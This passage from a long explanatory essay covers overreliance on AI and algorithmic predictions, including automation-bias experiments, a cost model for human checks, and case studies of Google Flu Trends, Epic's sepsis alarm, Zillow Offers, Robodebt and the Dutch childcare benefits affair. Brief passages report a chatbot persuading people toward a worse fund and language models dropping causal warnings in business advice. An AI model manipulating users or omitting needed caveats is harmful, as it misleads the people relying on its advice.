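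Giving AI that much weight is not necessarily overtrust. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave some human forecasters an assistant designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, and it still improved their forecasts. A high opinion of AI also does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that participants rated AI advisers as more rational and trustworthy than human ones, but donated about the same amount whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody.

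AI advice can also remove the doubt that would lead someone to check. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment by Valerio Capraro and colleagues in which people could answer "I don't know". With AI advice available, the share who did so fell from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9% because people trusted wrong answers, while their confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Paying them barely helped. The drop in accuracy depends on how often the AI was wrong on these questions, and a better AI might have raised accuracy instead. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more worrying, because people who think they know the answer have little reason to look further.

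Laboratory studies probably exaggerate the problem among experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Most of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts on unfamiliar tasks, and the rest found much weaker evidence of bias. These results are more reassuring about specialists with time to think than about officials who have to clear hundreds of files a week, because the officials' situation may be closer to that of the online workers.

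### When a check costs more than it saves

People can stop checking without being lazy or biased. Suppose a system is wrong with probability *p*, and each error that gets through causes a loss *L*. A check costs *c* and finds an error, if there is one, with probability *d*. Without checks, the average loss per case is *pL*. With checks, it is the cost of the check plus the loss from errors that the check misses. Checking therefore pays only if

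$$c+(1-d)\,pL<pL \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{c}{dL}$$

If a check costs $50 and finds half of all errors, and an error costs $10,000, checking saves money only when the system is wrong in more than 1% of cases. An institution whose system is wrong in 0.9% of cases is right to stop checking, because it loses on average $90 per case without checks and $95 with them.

Now suppose the error rate rises to 5% because the population has changed. The institution loses $500 per case without checks and would lose $300 with them, so it should start checking again. But because it stopped checking, it doesn't know that the error rate has risen. If it handles 1,000 cases a month, not checking costs it an extra $200,000 a month.

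The formula understates the value of a check because it counts only the error that the check might catch in the current case. Each check also provides evidence about the error rate, which matters for every later case. This can justify checking a few cases even when the error rate appears to be below the threshold.

Higher stakes lower the threshold. If the loss is $1 million and the other figures are unchanged, the threshold is 0.01%, so people should keep checking a system that errs only once in 5,000 cases (0.02%). But checks on difficult predictions are often expensive. If the only useful check is a $20,000 study by a team of human forecasters, the threshold rises to 4%.

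As a system improves, its remaining errors may also become harder for people to recognise. If a reviewer catches only one in 20 errors, the threshold in the original example rises from 1% to 10%. Improvement can therefore weaken the case for human checks both by making errors rarer and by making the remaining ones harder to find. The second effect is not evidence that the system is safe.

### Dell'Acqua's recruiters

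In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people put in less effort. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job, and asked them to select candidates only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew which selections were correct. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

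He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three systems, and told those with AI roughly how accurate their system was. They got feedback on the first 12 applications, which were practice, but not on the remaining 32, which provided the results below. The figures are adjusted for differences between recruiters.

| Accuracy of the AI | How often recruiters followed it | Seconds per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
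|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85% system spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% system, a statistically significant difference, but about as much time as recruiters with no AI. The weaker system seems to have made people more careful than usual, while the better one left them about as careful as they would have been without it. The number of clicks, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, did not differ significantly.

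The evidence that better AI led to worse decisions is weak. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking" and says that recruiters with the weaker AI outperformed those with the better one. But their shares of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time if the two systems had the same effect. The difference is larger on a ten-point scale that also accounts for the recruiters' confidence, though still only borderline significant (p-values of 0.05 and 0.06).

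Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson, that the recruiters relied on the AI too little. Recruiters who had accepted every recommendation from the 85% system would have been right 85% of the time. By overriding it they got 74%, so per 100 applications they introduced about 11 more errors than they corrected. Collins also notes that the instructions described the better system as making "a few" mistakes and the weaker one as making "some", so the wording may have affected the recruiters more than the accuracy figures did. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to.

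Dell'Acqua's theoretical model helps to explain the disagreement. It is a version of the checking threshold in which a careful look always gives the right answer. People with a useless AI check every case and people with a perfect AI check none, and neither group makes mistakes. With an AI in between, people skip some of the cases in which it is wrong, so making a poor AI somewhat better can make decisions worse. But this result depends on people being right whenever they try, and the recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time. Collins's conclusion depends on somebody having measured the AI's accuracy on cases like these, which Dell'Acqua had done but many institutions have not.

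Advice can reduce people's effort even when it is correct. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 chess players play full games and showed them the best move at certain critical moments. The players made better moves at those moments but more mistakes on the moves that followed. They still did better overall than without help. Such mistakes would matter more in a job where the AI handles the routine cases and people handle the exceptions.

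### Why institutions check too little

The saving from dropping checks is easier to see than the losses that may follow. In the example with a 1% threshold, checking 100,000 cases a year costs $5 million. At an error rate of 0.9%, the checks prevent $4.5 million in losses, so dropping them is sensible. At 5%, they would prevent $25 million. The $5 million appears in the budget, while the losses prevented are an estimate and might fall largely on patients or customers. Bengio and colleagues add that pressure on companies and governments to deploy AI quickly leaves less time to study how people come to rely on it.

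The person who does the checking also has different incentives from the institution. Suppose a check costs $50 and catches half of all errors. If an error costs the institution $10,000, checking is worthwhile for the institution when the system's error rate is above 1%. But suppose the employee bears the whole cost of the check, in unpaid time or a missed target, and expects the error to do only $500 of harm to their own career. Checking is then worthwhile for the employee only when the error rate is above 20%, so they are better off accepting output without a check even from a system that is wrong one time in six.

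There is some evidence that people check more when they feel responsible. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots in a flight simulator. Those who felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. But the researchers' attempt to make some pilots more accountable had no significant effect. Perhaps careful pilots tend to feel more accountable, in which case managers may achieve little by telling staff that they are responsible for the outcome.

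Fear of blame can make people follow a system even when they think it is wrong. Someone who makes a mistake by following the official tool can point to the tool, but someone who overrides it has to defend their own judgement. Suppose a mistake after overriding brings four times as much blame as a mistake after following. If the chance that the system is wrong is *q*, overriding brings less expected blame only when 4(1 − *q*) < *q*, or *q* > 80%. An employee trying to avoid blame will follow the system even when 70% sure it is wrong. Where a profession instead blames people for trusting software over their own judgement, the same reasoning leads to undertrust.

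An institution that has not tested a system may also rely on the vendor's figure for the error rate, which the vendor has an interest in understating. Customers do not reliably correct for such interests. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as persuasive when participants knew that a bank provided it and had an interest in their choice.

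An AI's output may lack the warnings that would prompt a user to check it. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested four leading language models on correlations that did not establish cause and effect. The models warned about this in 92 to 100% of their answers to academic prompts, but in only 7 to 18% of their answers to prompts asking for practical business advice. Asking them to reconsider the causal relationships brought most of the warnings back, but only a user who already suspects a problem would think to ask.

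### The case for following the algorithm

Human checks are worth having only if people can improve on the system, and often they can't. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions with simple statistical formulas, and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. In 1979 Robyn Dawes showed that even crude formulas, which add up the relevant factors without carefully chosen weights, can outperform experts. One reason is that a formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, while an expert's answer may depend on the previous case or the time of day.

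According to Collins, studies usually find that people predict better with a good algorithm's help than without it, but still worse than the algorithm does alone. They override it too often, and in the wrong cases. The argument for overriding is strongest when the person has information that the algorithm lacks, such as that a patient has stopped taking a medicine.

Many people nevertheless resist algorithms, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make equivalent mistakes. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports that people often reject an algorithm even when they know that it is more accurate and that rejecting it will cost them money. People who expect a machine to be nearly perfect may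 take one error as proof that it is broken.

Other experiments have found the reverse, which researchers call algorithm appreciation. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises eight experiments by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore. People making estimates and forecasts were more receptive to the same kind of advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experts often ignored the algorithm's advice. Dell'Acqua's results fit this pattern. With the near-perfect AI, less experienced recruiters were 17 percentage points more accurate than similar recruiters without AI, while experienced recruiters gained 11 points.

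Appreciation is therefore most likely when people have not seen the system fail, have no firm view of their own and would otherwise rely on another person's advice. Aversion is most likely among experts and people who have just seen the system make a mistake. But seeing mistakes does not always deter people. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants learned that an AI adviser had been wrong four times out of four. On the next question, chosen because they were unsure of the answer, 61% still ended up agreeing with it.

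Luck can therefore lead some people to overtrust a system and others to undertrust it. Suppose a diagnostic tool is wrong in 1% of cases, and each of many doctors uses it on 100 patients. About 37% of the doctors will see no errors and may conclude that checking is a waste of time. The others will see at least one, and some may abandon a tool that is more accurate than they are. The hospital could correct both impressions by measuring the tool's accuracy across all the doctors' cases.

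## What went wrong with predictions of flu, sepsis and house prices?

Comparing predictions with what happened can reveal errors that users have stopped looking for. Outside researchers did this for Google's estimates of flu and for an alarm that hospitals use to detect sepsis. Zillow, an American property website, discovered its own errors when it had to value thousands of houses it had bought. These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they do not show how often predictions fail, but they show how a promising model can disappoint in use and how long institutions can take to respond.

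### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness, usually after a delay of about two weeks. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends to estimate this share sooner. People often search for their symptoms before they see a doctor, so a rise in certain searches might reveal an outbreak early. According to *What Happens When Big Data Blunders?* in Communications of the ACM, Google thought it could produce estimates up to two weeks before the CDC.

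Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 past CDC flu figures and kept the terms that matched best. If an irrelevant term has a one-in-a-million chance of tracking past flu closely, 50 million of them will produce about 50 good matches by chance, and the finished model used only 45 terms. This problem is called overfitting, where a model learns coincidences in old data that do not carry over to new data. For example, searches about high-school basketball followed the flu figures, presumably because both peak in winter. The engineers removed those terms by hand, but other terms that merely tracked the season could have stayed in.

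Flu Trends was unusually easy to test, because the actual figures came out about two weeks after each estimate. In 2009 it completely missed the start of the swine flu pandemic, which began outside the normal flu season, and Google revised the model that year. In 2010 Sharad Goel and colleagues found that Flu Trends was not much more accurate than a simple projection from the CDC's earlier figures.

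*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the estimates from Google's revised model were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. They exceeded the CDC's figures by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and at one point in the next season they were more than double. Few people outside the field noticed until *Nature* reported the gap in February 2013.

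The most common explanation was that alarming news coverage had led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues thought this could not fully explain the errors, because the estimates had been too high for two years and the model had worked during earlier scares. They suspected Google's changes to its search engine. In June 2011 Google announced that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Someone who typed "fever" might then search for flu treatments, and the model would count that as a sign of flu. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, did rise and fall with the model's errors. If this explanation is right, Google caused the distribution shift that made its model inaccurate. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because Google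 never published the 45 search terms the model used.

Forecasters could correct much of the error without knowing its cause, because one week's error helped to predict the next week's and the CDC kept publishing figures to compare with. Suppose Flu Trends estimated 6% two weeks ago and the CDC now reports that the true figure was 4%, a third lower. If Flu Trends gives 7.5% this week, a sensible first correction is to cut that by a third as well, to 5%. Lazer and colleagues tested a more careful version of this correction.

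| Method | Average error, in percentage points of doctor visits |
|---|---|
| Flu Trends alone | 0.49 |
| Older CDC figures, adjusted for the season | 0.31 |
| Both, plus Flu Trends' recent errors | 0.23 |

Combining Flu Trends with the CDC figures cut Flu Trends' error by about half. The combination also did about 25% better than the CDC figures alone, so the searches did contain useful information. People overtrusted Flu Trends when they relied on it alone.

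Google announced changes to the model in October 2013. Lazer and colleagues evaluated it over the following season in "Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick", and Google later closed the service.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. In 2018 Epic, a company that sells medical-records software, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alarm, and Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8.

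Epic tested its sepsis model at three health organisations and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), from the University of Michigan, was the first large independent test to draw wide attention. It found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays (18%), but only 12% of those alarms were correct, and it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

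Doctors learned nothing new from many of the correct alarms. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alarms.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came partly from different definitions of sepsis. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Malcom reports an explanation from Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records, which vary between hospitals, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition. But a model that predicts when doctors will recognise sepsis gives them limited help with cases they have missed.

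### How antibiotics flattered the model

Epic's model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so this input lets the model copy their suspicion. Suppose doctors order antibiotics for 76% of patients with sepsis and 10% of other patients. A "model" that reports only whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics would have an AUROC of

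$$\frac{0.76+0.90}{2}=0.83$$

which is the top of Epic's range. (For a yes-or-no signal, AUROC is the average of the share of positive cases it flags and the share of negative cases it leaves alone.) This signal would look impressive in a test but could never warn a doctor of anything.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues checked how much the Epic model depended on such signals. They scored it on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, each time leaving out predictions made after a certain point. They also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no information about doctors' orders.

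| Predictions included | Epic model's AUROC | Comparison model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | – |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Only those before doctors ordered any related test or treatment | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the Epic model did no better than guessing. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

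Antibiotics probably explain only part of the drop. Of the individual orders that Kamran and colleagues examined, blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood, had the largest effect. Leaving out predictions made after one was ordered lowered the AUROC to 0.53. Early prediction is also harder because the hospital knows less about the patient. The comparison model could not draw on doctors' orders, yet its AUROC fell by 0.09 between the second and third rows, compared with 0.15 for Epic's. Lack of early information may therefore account for more than half of Epic's drop between those rows.

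### Did the alarm work anywhere?

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the first version of Epic's sepsis model, covering more than 900,000 patients, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Performance varied widely between hospitals. In one network of nine, the AUROC ranged from 0.54, close to guessing, to 0.72. One possible reason, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

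Epic's figures were inflated for some products but not others. Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79 for Epic's general deterioration model, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own tests. For Epic's end-of-life model, they found 0.76, compared with 0.89 in Epic's tests. A hospital could not have known which figures to trust without testing the models itself.

An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using the sepsis model had published studies showing benefits to patients. The best example is a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. MetroHealth reports that patients received antibiotics sooner and had more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the alerts. An alarm with a mediocre AUROC can therefore still be useful, perhaps because it prompts busy staff to act on suspicions they already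 have. The trial is better evidence than any AUROC that the alarm helped patients in that department, but it does not show that the alarm helped in other hospitals.

The Epic sepsis model did worse at two emergency departments in Houston, which switched on its first version in December 2022, more than a year after the Michigan study. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined all 145,885 visits in 2023. Only 7.6% of the alarms came within the six hours before sepsis began. Among patients who had both an alarm and sepsis, half of the alarms came after onset, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

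### Version 2, and why most of its alarms are still false

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model, applies an international definition of sepsis and can be retrained on each hospital's records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. They ran version 1 in the background on the same patients. Version 2 was better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 on predictions made before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis, so it largely passed the test that version 1 had failed at Michigan.

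To compare sites, Wong and colleagues set the alarm at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Share of visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that triggers the alarm | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
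| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The last column is the positive predictive value. Michigan's 13% may seem surprisingly low for a model with an AUROC of 0.82, but it follows from the rarity of sepsis. Take 1,000 visits. About 41 patients have sepsis, and the alarm catches 60% of them, or about 25. The other 959 do not have sepsis. The model's specificity, the share of these patients for whom it correctly stays silent, is 83%. It therefore raises a false alarm for the remaining 17%, or about 163 patients. The share of correct alarms is

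$$\frac{0.60\times 0.041}{0.60\times 0.041+0.17\times 0.959}=\frac{0.0246}{0.0246+0.1630}\approx 0.13$$

The same arithmetic explains why MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but not the highest share of correct alarms, since sepsis was rarest there.

Whether 13% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If a nurse spends five minutes with each flagged patient, finding one case of sepsis takes about 40 minutes, which could well be worth it. If every alarm leads to strong antibiotics, about seven patients receive unnecessary treatment for each one who needs it.

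A hospital also cannot copy another's triggering score. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a triggering score of 14, while Emory could use 37. With Emory's setting, Michigan would have had fewer false alarms but missed more cases.

Even the 60% figure overstates how often the alarm gives useful warning. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. An alarm that catches 60% of the remaining 70% gives useful warning in only about 42% of all sepsis cases.

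Staff also see more false alarms than these figures suggest, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and the table counts each visit once. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated version 2 both ways at three hospitals near Boston that had not retrained it. When they counted each stay once, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alarms for every correct one. When they counted each prediction and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for every correct one. Retraining would probably have helped, since Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over a 12-hour window at the four systems that had retrained the model.

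Some hospitals now test a sepsis model before they turn on its alarms. Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, did a silent run, in which the model made live predictions that clinicians could not see. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. At the alarm threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms under the definition used in training, the model would have flagged 21% of visits, and about 11% of those alarms would have been correct.

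None of these studies shows that version 2 saves lives. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and a good AUROC cannot replace a trial like MetroHealth's.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow Offers, which began in 2018, bought houses, renovated them and resold them. To decide how much to pay, Zillow had to predict what each house would sell for several months later.

A house-price forecast can be clearly checked against the resale price, but only once the house sells. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It was therefore buying homes based on new forecasts about three times as fast as it was learning how accurate its earlier forecasts had been.

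Zillow announced the failure in November 2021. In its quarterly results, Zillow Group (2021) reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It also expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought but had presumably agreed to buy, since it had stopped signing new purchase contracts in October. Both figures were partly predictions, since they depended on Zillow's latest estimates of future prices.

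Zillow's explanation changed within weeks. In October it blamed the pause in buying houses on a backlog of renovations and limited "operational capacity", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). In November the chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Both explanations could be true, because a house that waits for builders sells later, so the company has to predict its price further ahead. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that Zillow found it too hard to forecast prices about six months ahead.

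### Forecast error and the decision to buy thousands of homes

The $304 million comes to about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 homes bought that quarter. Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so it had overpaid by roughly 8%. An 8% error on one house is unremarkable. On a tenth as many homes, the same error would have cost about $30 million, which would not have threatened a company with $3.2 billion in cash and investments.

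Errors in estimating home prices tend to cancel out as a company buys more homes if the errors are independent. If each estimate were off by $31,000, and equally likely to be too high or too low, the typical total error on 9,680 homes would be only about $3 million, because the total of independent errors grows with the square root of the number of homes. But if the whole market turns out weaker than the company expected, the company overpays for nearly every home, and the total error grows in proportion to the number it buys. Buying in many cities helps only if prices in those cities move separately.

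Zillow therefore lost money on a typical house because of its forecast, and lost so much overall because it decided to buy at scale. Barton mentioned both in his statement, which said that continuing to expand would bring "too much earnings and balance-sheet volatility". Fortune (2021) reports that he thought expanding might put the entire company at risk. A cautious buyer with the same forecasts could have bought fewer homes, or offered less for each, until it had seen more of them resold.

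### Which owners accept an offer?

A house buyer can lose money even when its valuations are right on average, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. They know about problems such as a damp basement or noisy neighbours, and can compare the offer with others. Economists call this adverse selection.

Suppose a company values 200 homes that are each really worth $400,000. It offers $20,000 too much for 100 of them and $20,000 too little for the other 100, so its average error is zero. If 60 owners accept the high offers and 20 accept the low ones, the company overpays on its 80 purchases by an average of

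$$\frac{60\times \$20{,}000-20\times \$20{,}000}{80}=\$10{,}000$$

The company would find no bias if it tested its predictions for all 200 homes together, and would see the problem only if it separately tested those for the homes it bought.

Adverse selection may also get worse when a market slows. If the company's valuations are slow to fall, more of its offers are too high and more owners accept them, so it buys most when its errors are largest. This could explain Zillow's rapid buying in the third quarter, but so could a decision to expand. The $304 million figure does not separate the effect of sellers' choices from that of a weaker market. Barton blamed unpredictable prices, which are a different problem from adverse selection. A company that always overpays by $10,000 can lower its offers by that amount and buy fewer homes, but it cannot make the same correction for a fall in prices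 that it did not foresee.

Zillow closed the business over the following quarters and cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 staff.

### Why did the three cases end differently?

All three organisations expected more accuracy than they got, and each had assumed more favourable conditions than its model met in use. Google's model relied on stable search habits, which Google itself was probably changing. Epic's tests gave its model credit for patients whose sepsis doctors had already recognised, and Zillow expected house prices to be more predictable than they were. All three kinds of prediction still had some value. Search data improved on the CDC's own figures, the first sepsis alarm helped patients in at least one emergency department, and an 8% error in a house price is tolerable for many purposes.

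How quickly organisations responded had little to do with how hard the errors were to find. Flu estimates were the easiest to check because official figures came out every week, but Google let them run too high for about two years. Zillow needed months to find out that it had misjudged a house's price, yet it stopped buying houses and closed that business soon after it saw the losses. One plausible reason is that Zillow was losing its own money. Google lost little when Flu Trends was wrong, and the harm from a bad sepsis alarm falls mainly on patients and nurses. Three cases are too few to prove this, but they are consistent with organisations acting fastest on errors that lose them money.

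The available remedies differed too. Google could have corrected much of its error with data the CDC was already publishing, and Zillow could have limited its losses by buying fewer homes. The sepsis model needed rebuilding, and it is the only one of the three known to have improved substantially after outsiders tested it. The tests may not have caused the improvement, since Epic told Becker's, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it began work on version 2 in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared. But independent tests gave hospitals a reason to replace version 1 and, later, good evidence that version 2 was more accurate. Even so, more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1 in August 2025, while 95 used version 2, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues cite.

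## What went wrong when governments automated decisions about citizens?

Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan each wrongly pursued at least tens of thousands of people over benefits for years. Zillow stopped buying houses soon after its errors began to cost it money, but a benefits agency that wrongly decides somebody was overpaid gains money, at least until a court makes it repay it.

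Simple rules caused most of the harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system applied rules that people had written. The Dutch tax office used a learned model to choose some of the families it checked, but officials and written rules determined what happened to those families next. The three cases are therefore little evidence of how accurate modern AI is, but better evidence of what a government may do with a prediction that nobody has to check.

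### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. Justice Jonathan Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, describes how, from about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services spread that income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged figure was higher and the person could not explain the difference, the department declared a debt.

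Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the second half. (Amounts here are in Australian dollars.)

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| What averaging assigns to her | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefits claimed? | No | Yes |

She now appears to have hidden $1,000 of earnings in every fortnight she claimed the benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200, the system calculates that she was overpaid by $400 a fortnight, or $5,200 in all. The department often added a 10% penalty, which would bring the debt to $5,720, even though she owes nothing.

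Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but she claimed no benefits then, so the two errors cannot cancel. The same problem affects most people with uneven earnings, because they tend to claim when they are earning less than their average. The method was therefore biased towards finding debts, even among people who had reported all their income.

For years before Robodebt, the department compared its records with the tax office's. A mismatch was a reason to investigate, according to the overview of the Royal Commission's report reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for exact pay records. Under Robodebt, the department treated the mismatch itself as the evidence, and from September 2016 it sent out 20,000 notices a week.

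The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Nobody measured how often the debts were wrong. A debt that rested only on averaging had no legal basis, but some of these people had been overpaid. The court settlement has a category for people whose recalculated debts were at least as large as what they had repaid.

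In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging. By January 2017 the media were widely reporting on people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was looking into the scheme. In April he concluded that the scheme raised accurate debts "based on the available information", and ministers used his report to answer critics. A law firm's draft advice in August 2018 said that averaging was not permissible, but the department that requested the advice never had it finalised. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, nearly five years after the first warning.

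The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal and another intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared four other people. It referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

Robodebt went wrong partly because of dishonesty, which a more accurate system would not have fixed. The department also trusted the scheme too much, expanding it without properly evaluating the pilots it had run in 2015.

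The government refunded about $746 million and cancelled the unpaid debts. It paid another $112 million under a 2021 settlement. In June 2026 the Federal Court replaced that settlement and approved up to $475 million more, after the Royal Commission had revealed documents about what officials knew. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the first payments were due between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments for individually assessed claims should start in mid-2028. The fixed payments are only $1,000 or $1,750 each.

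### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents who receive childcare benefit have to pay part of the cost themselves. Suppose a family received €10,000 and should have contributed €1,000, but paid only €800. A proportionate rule might reclaim a fifth of the benefit. The tax office instead applied an "all-or-nothing" rule, under which the family could have to repay the full €10,000. Better predictions could not have made this rule fair, because it did not involve any prediction.

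Predictions affected which families the Dutch tax office pursued. Under its "80/20" approach, it acted against whole groups of parents, such as the customers of a suspect childcare agency, on the assumption that about 80% of them were cheating. Even if this was right, about one parent in five was innocent. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, says that by taking this approach the tax office accepted the risk of pursuing law-abiding parents who had no means of redress. Parents whom officials judged to have acted with malice or gross negligence also could not repay in instalments.

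The tax office also used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk and select some for staff to check. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. NL Times (2020) reports that the tax office also treated dual nationality as grounds for suspicion. Risk profiles were outside the inquiry's scope, so its report cannot show how much of the harm began with the model.

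In August 2013 officials at the social affairs ministry warned that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who had not known the rules. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families in 2017, but ministers saw it as an isolated case. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019.

The harm to families went well beyond money. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, although this figure does not show how many of the removals the debts caused.

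By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 of them (63%) as victims, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). People chose whether to apply, so this percentage is not the error rate of the original decisions, which nobody seems to have measured.

The redress process also had trouble identifying victims. About 14,740 of them, a third of the total, failed an initial check and were recognized only in a fuller review, where officials had more time and information and parents had more room to tell their story.

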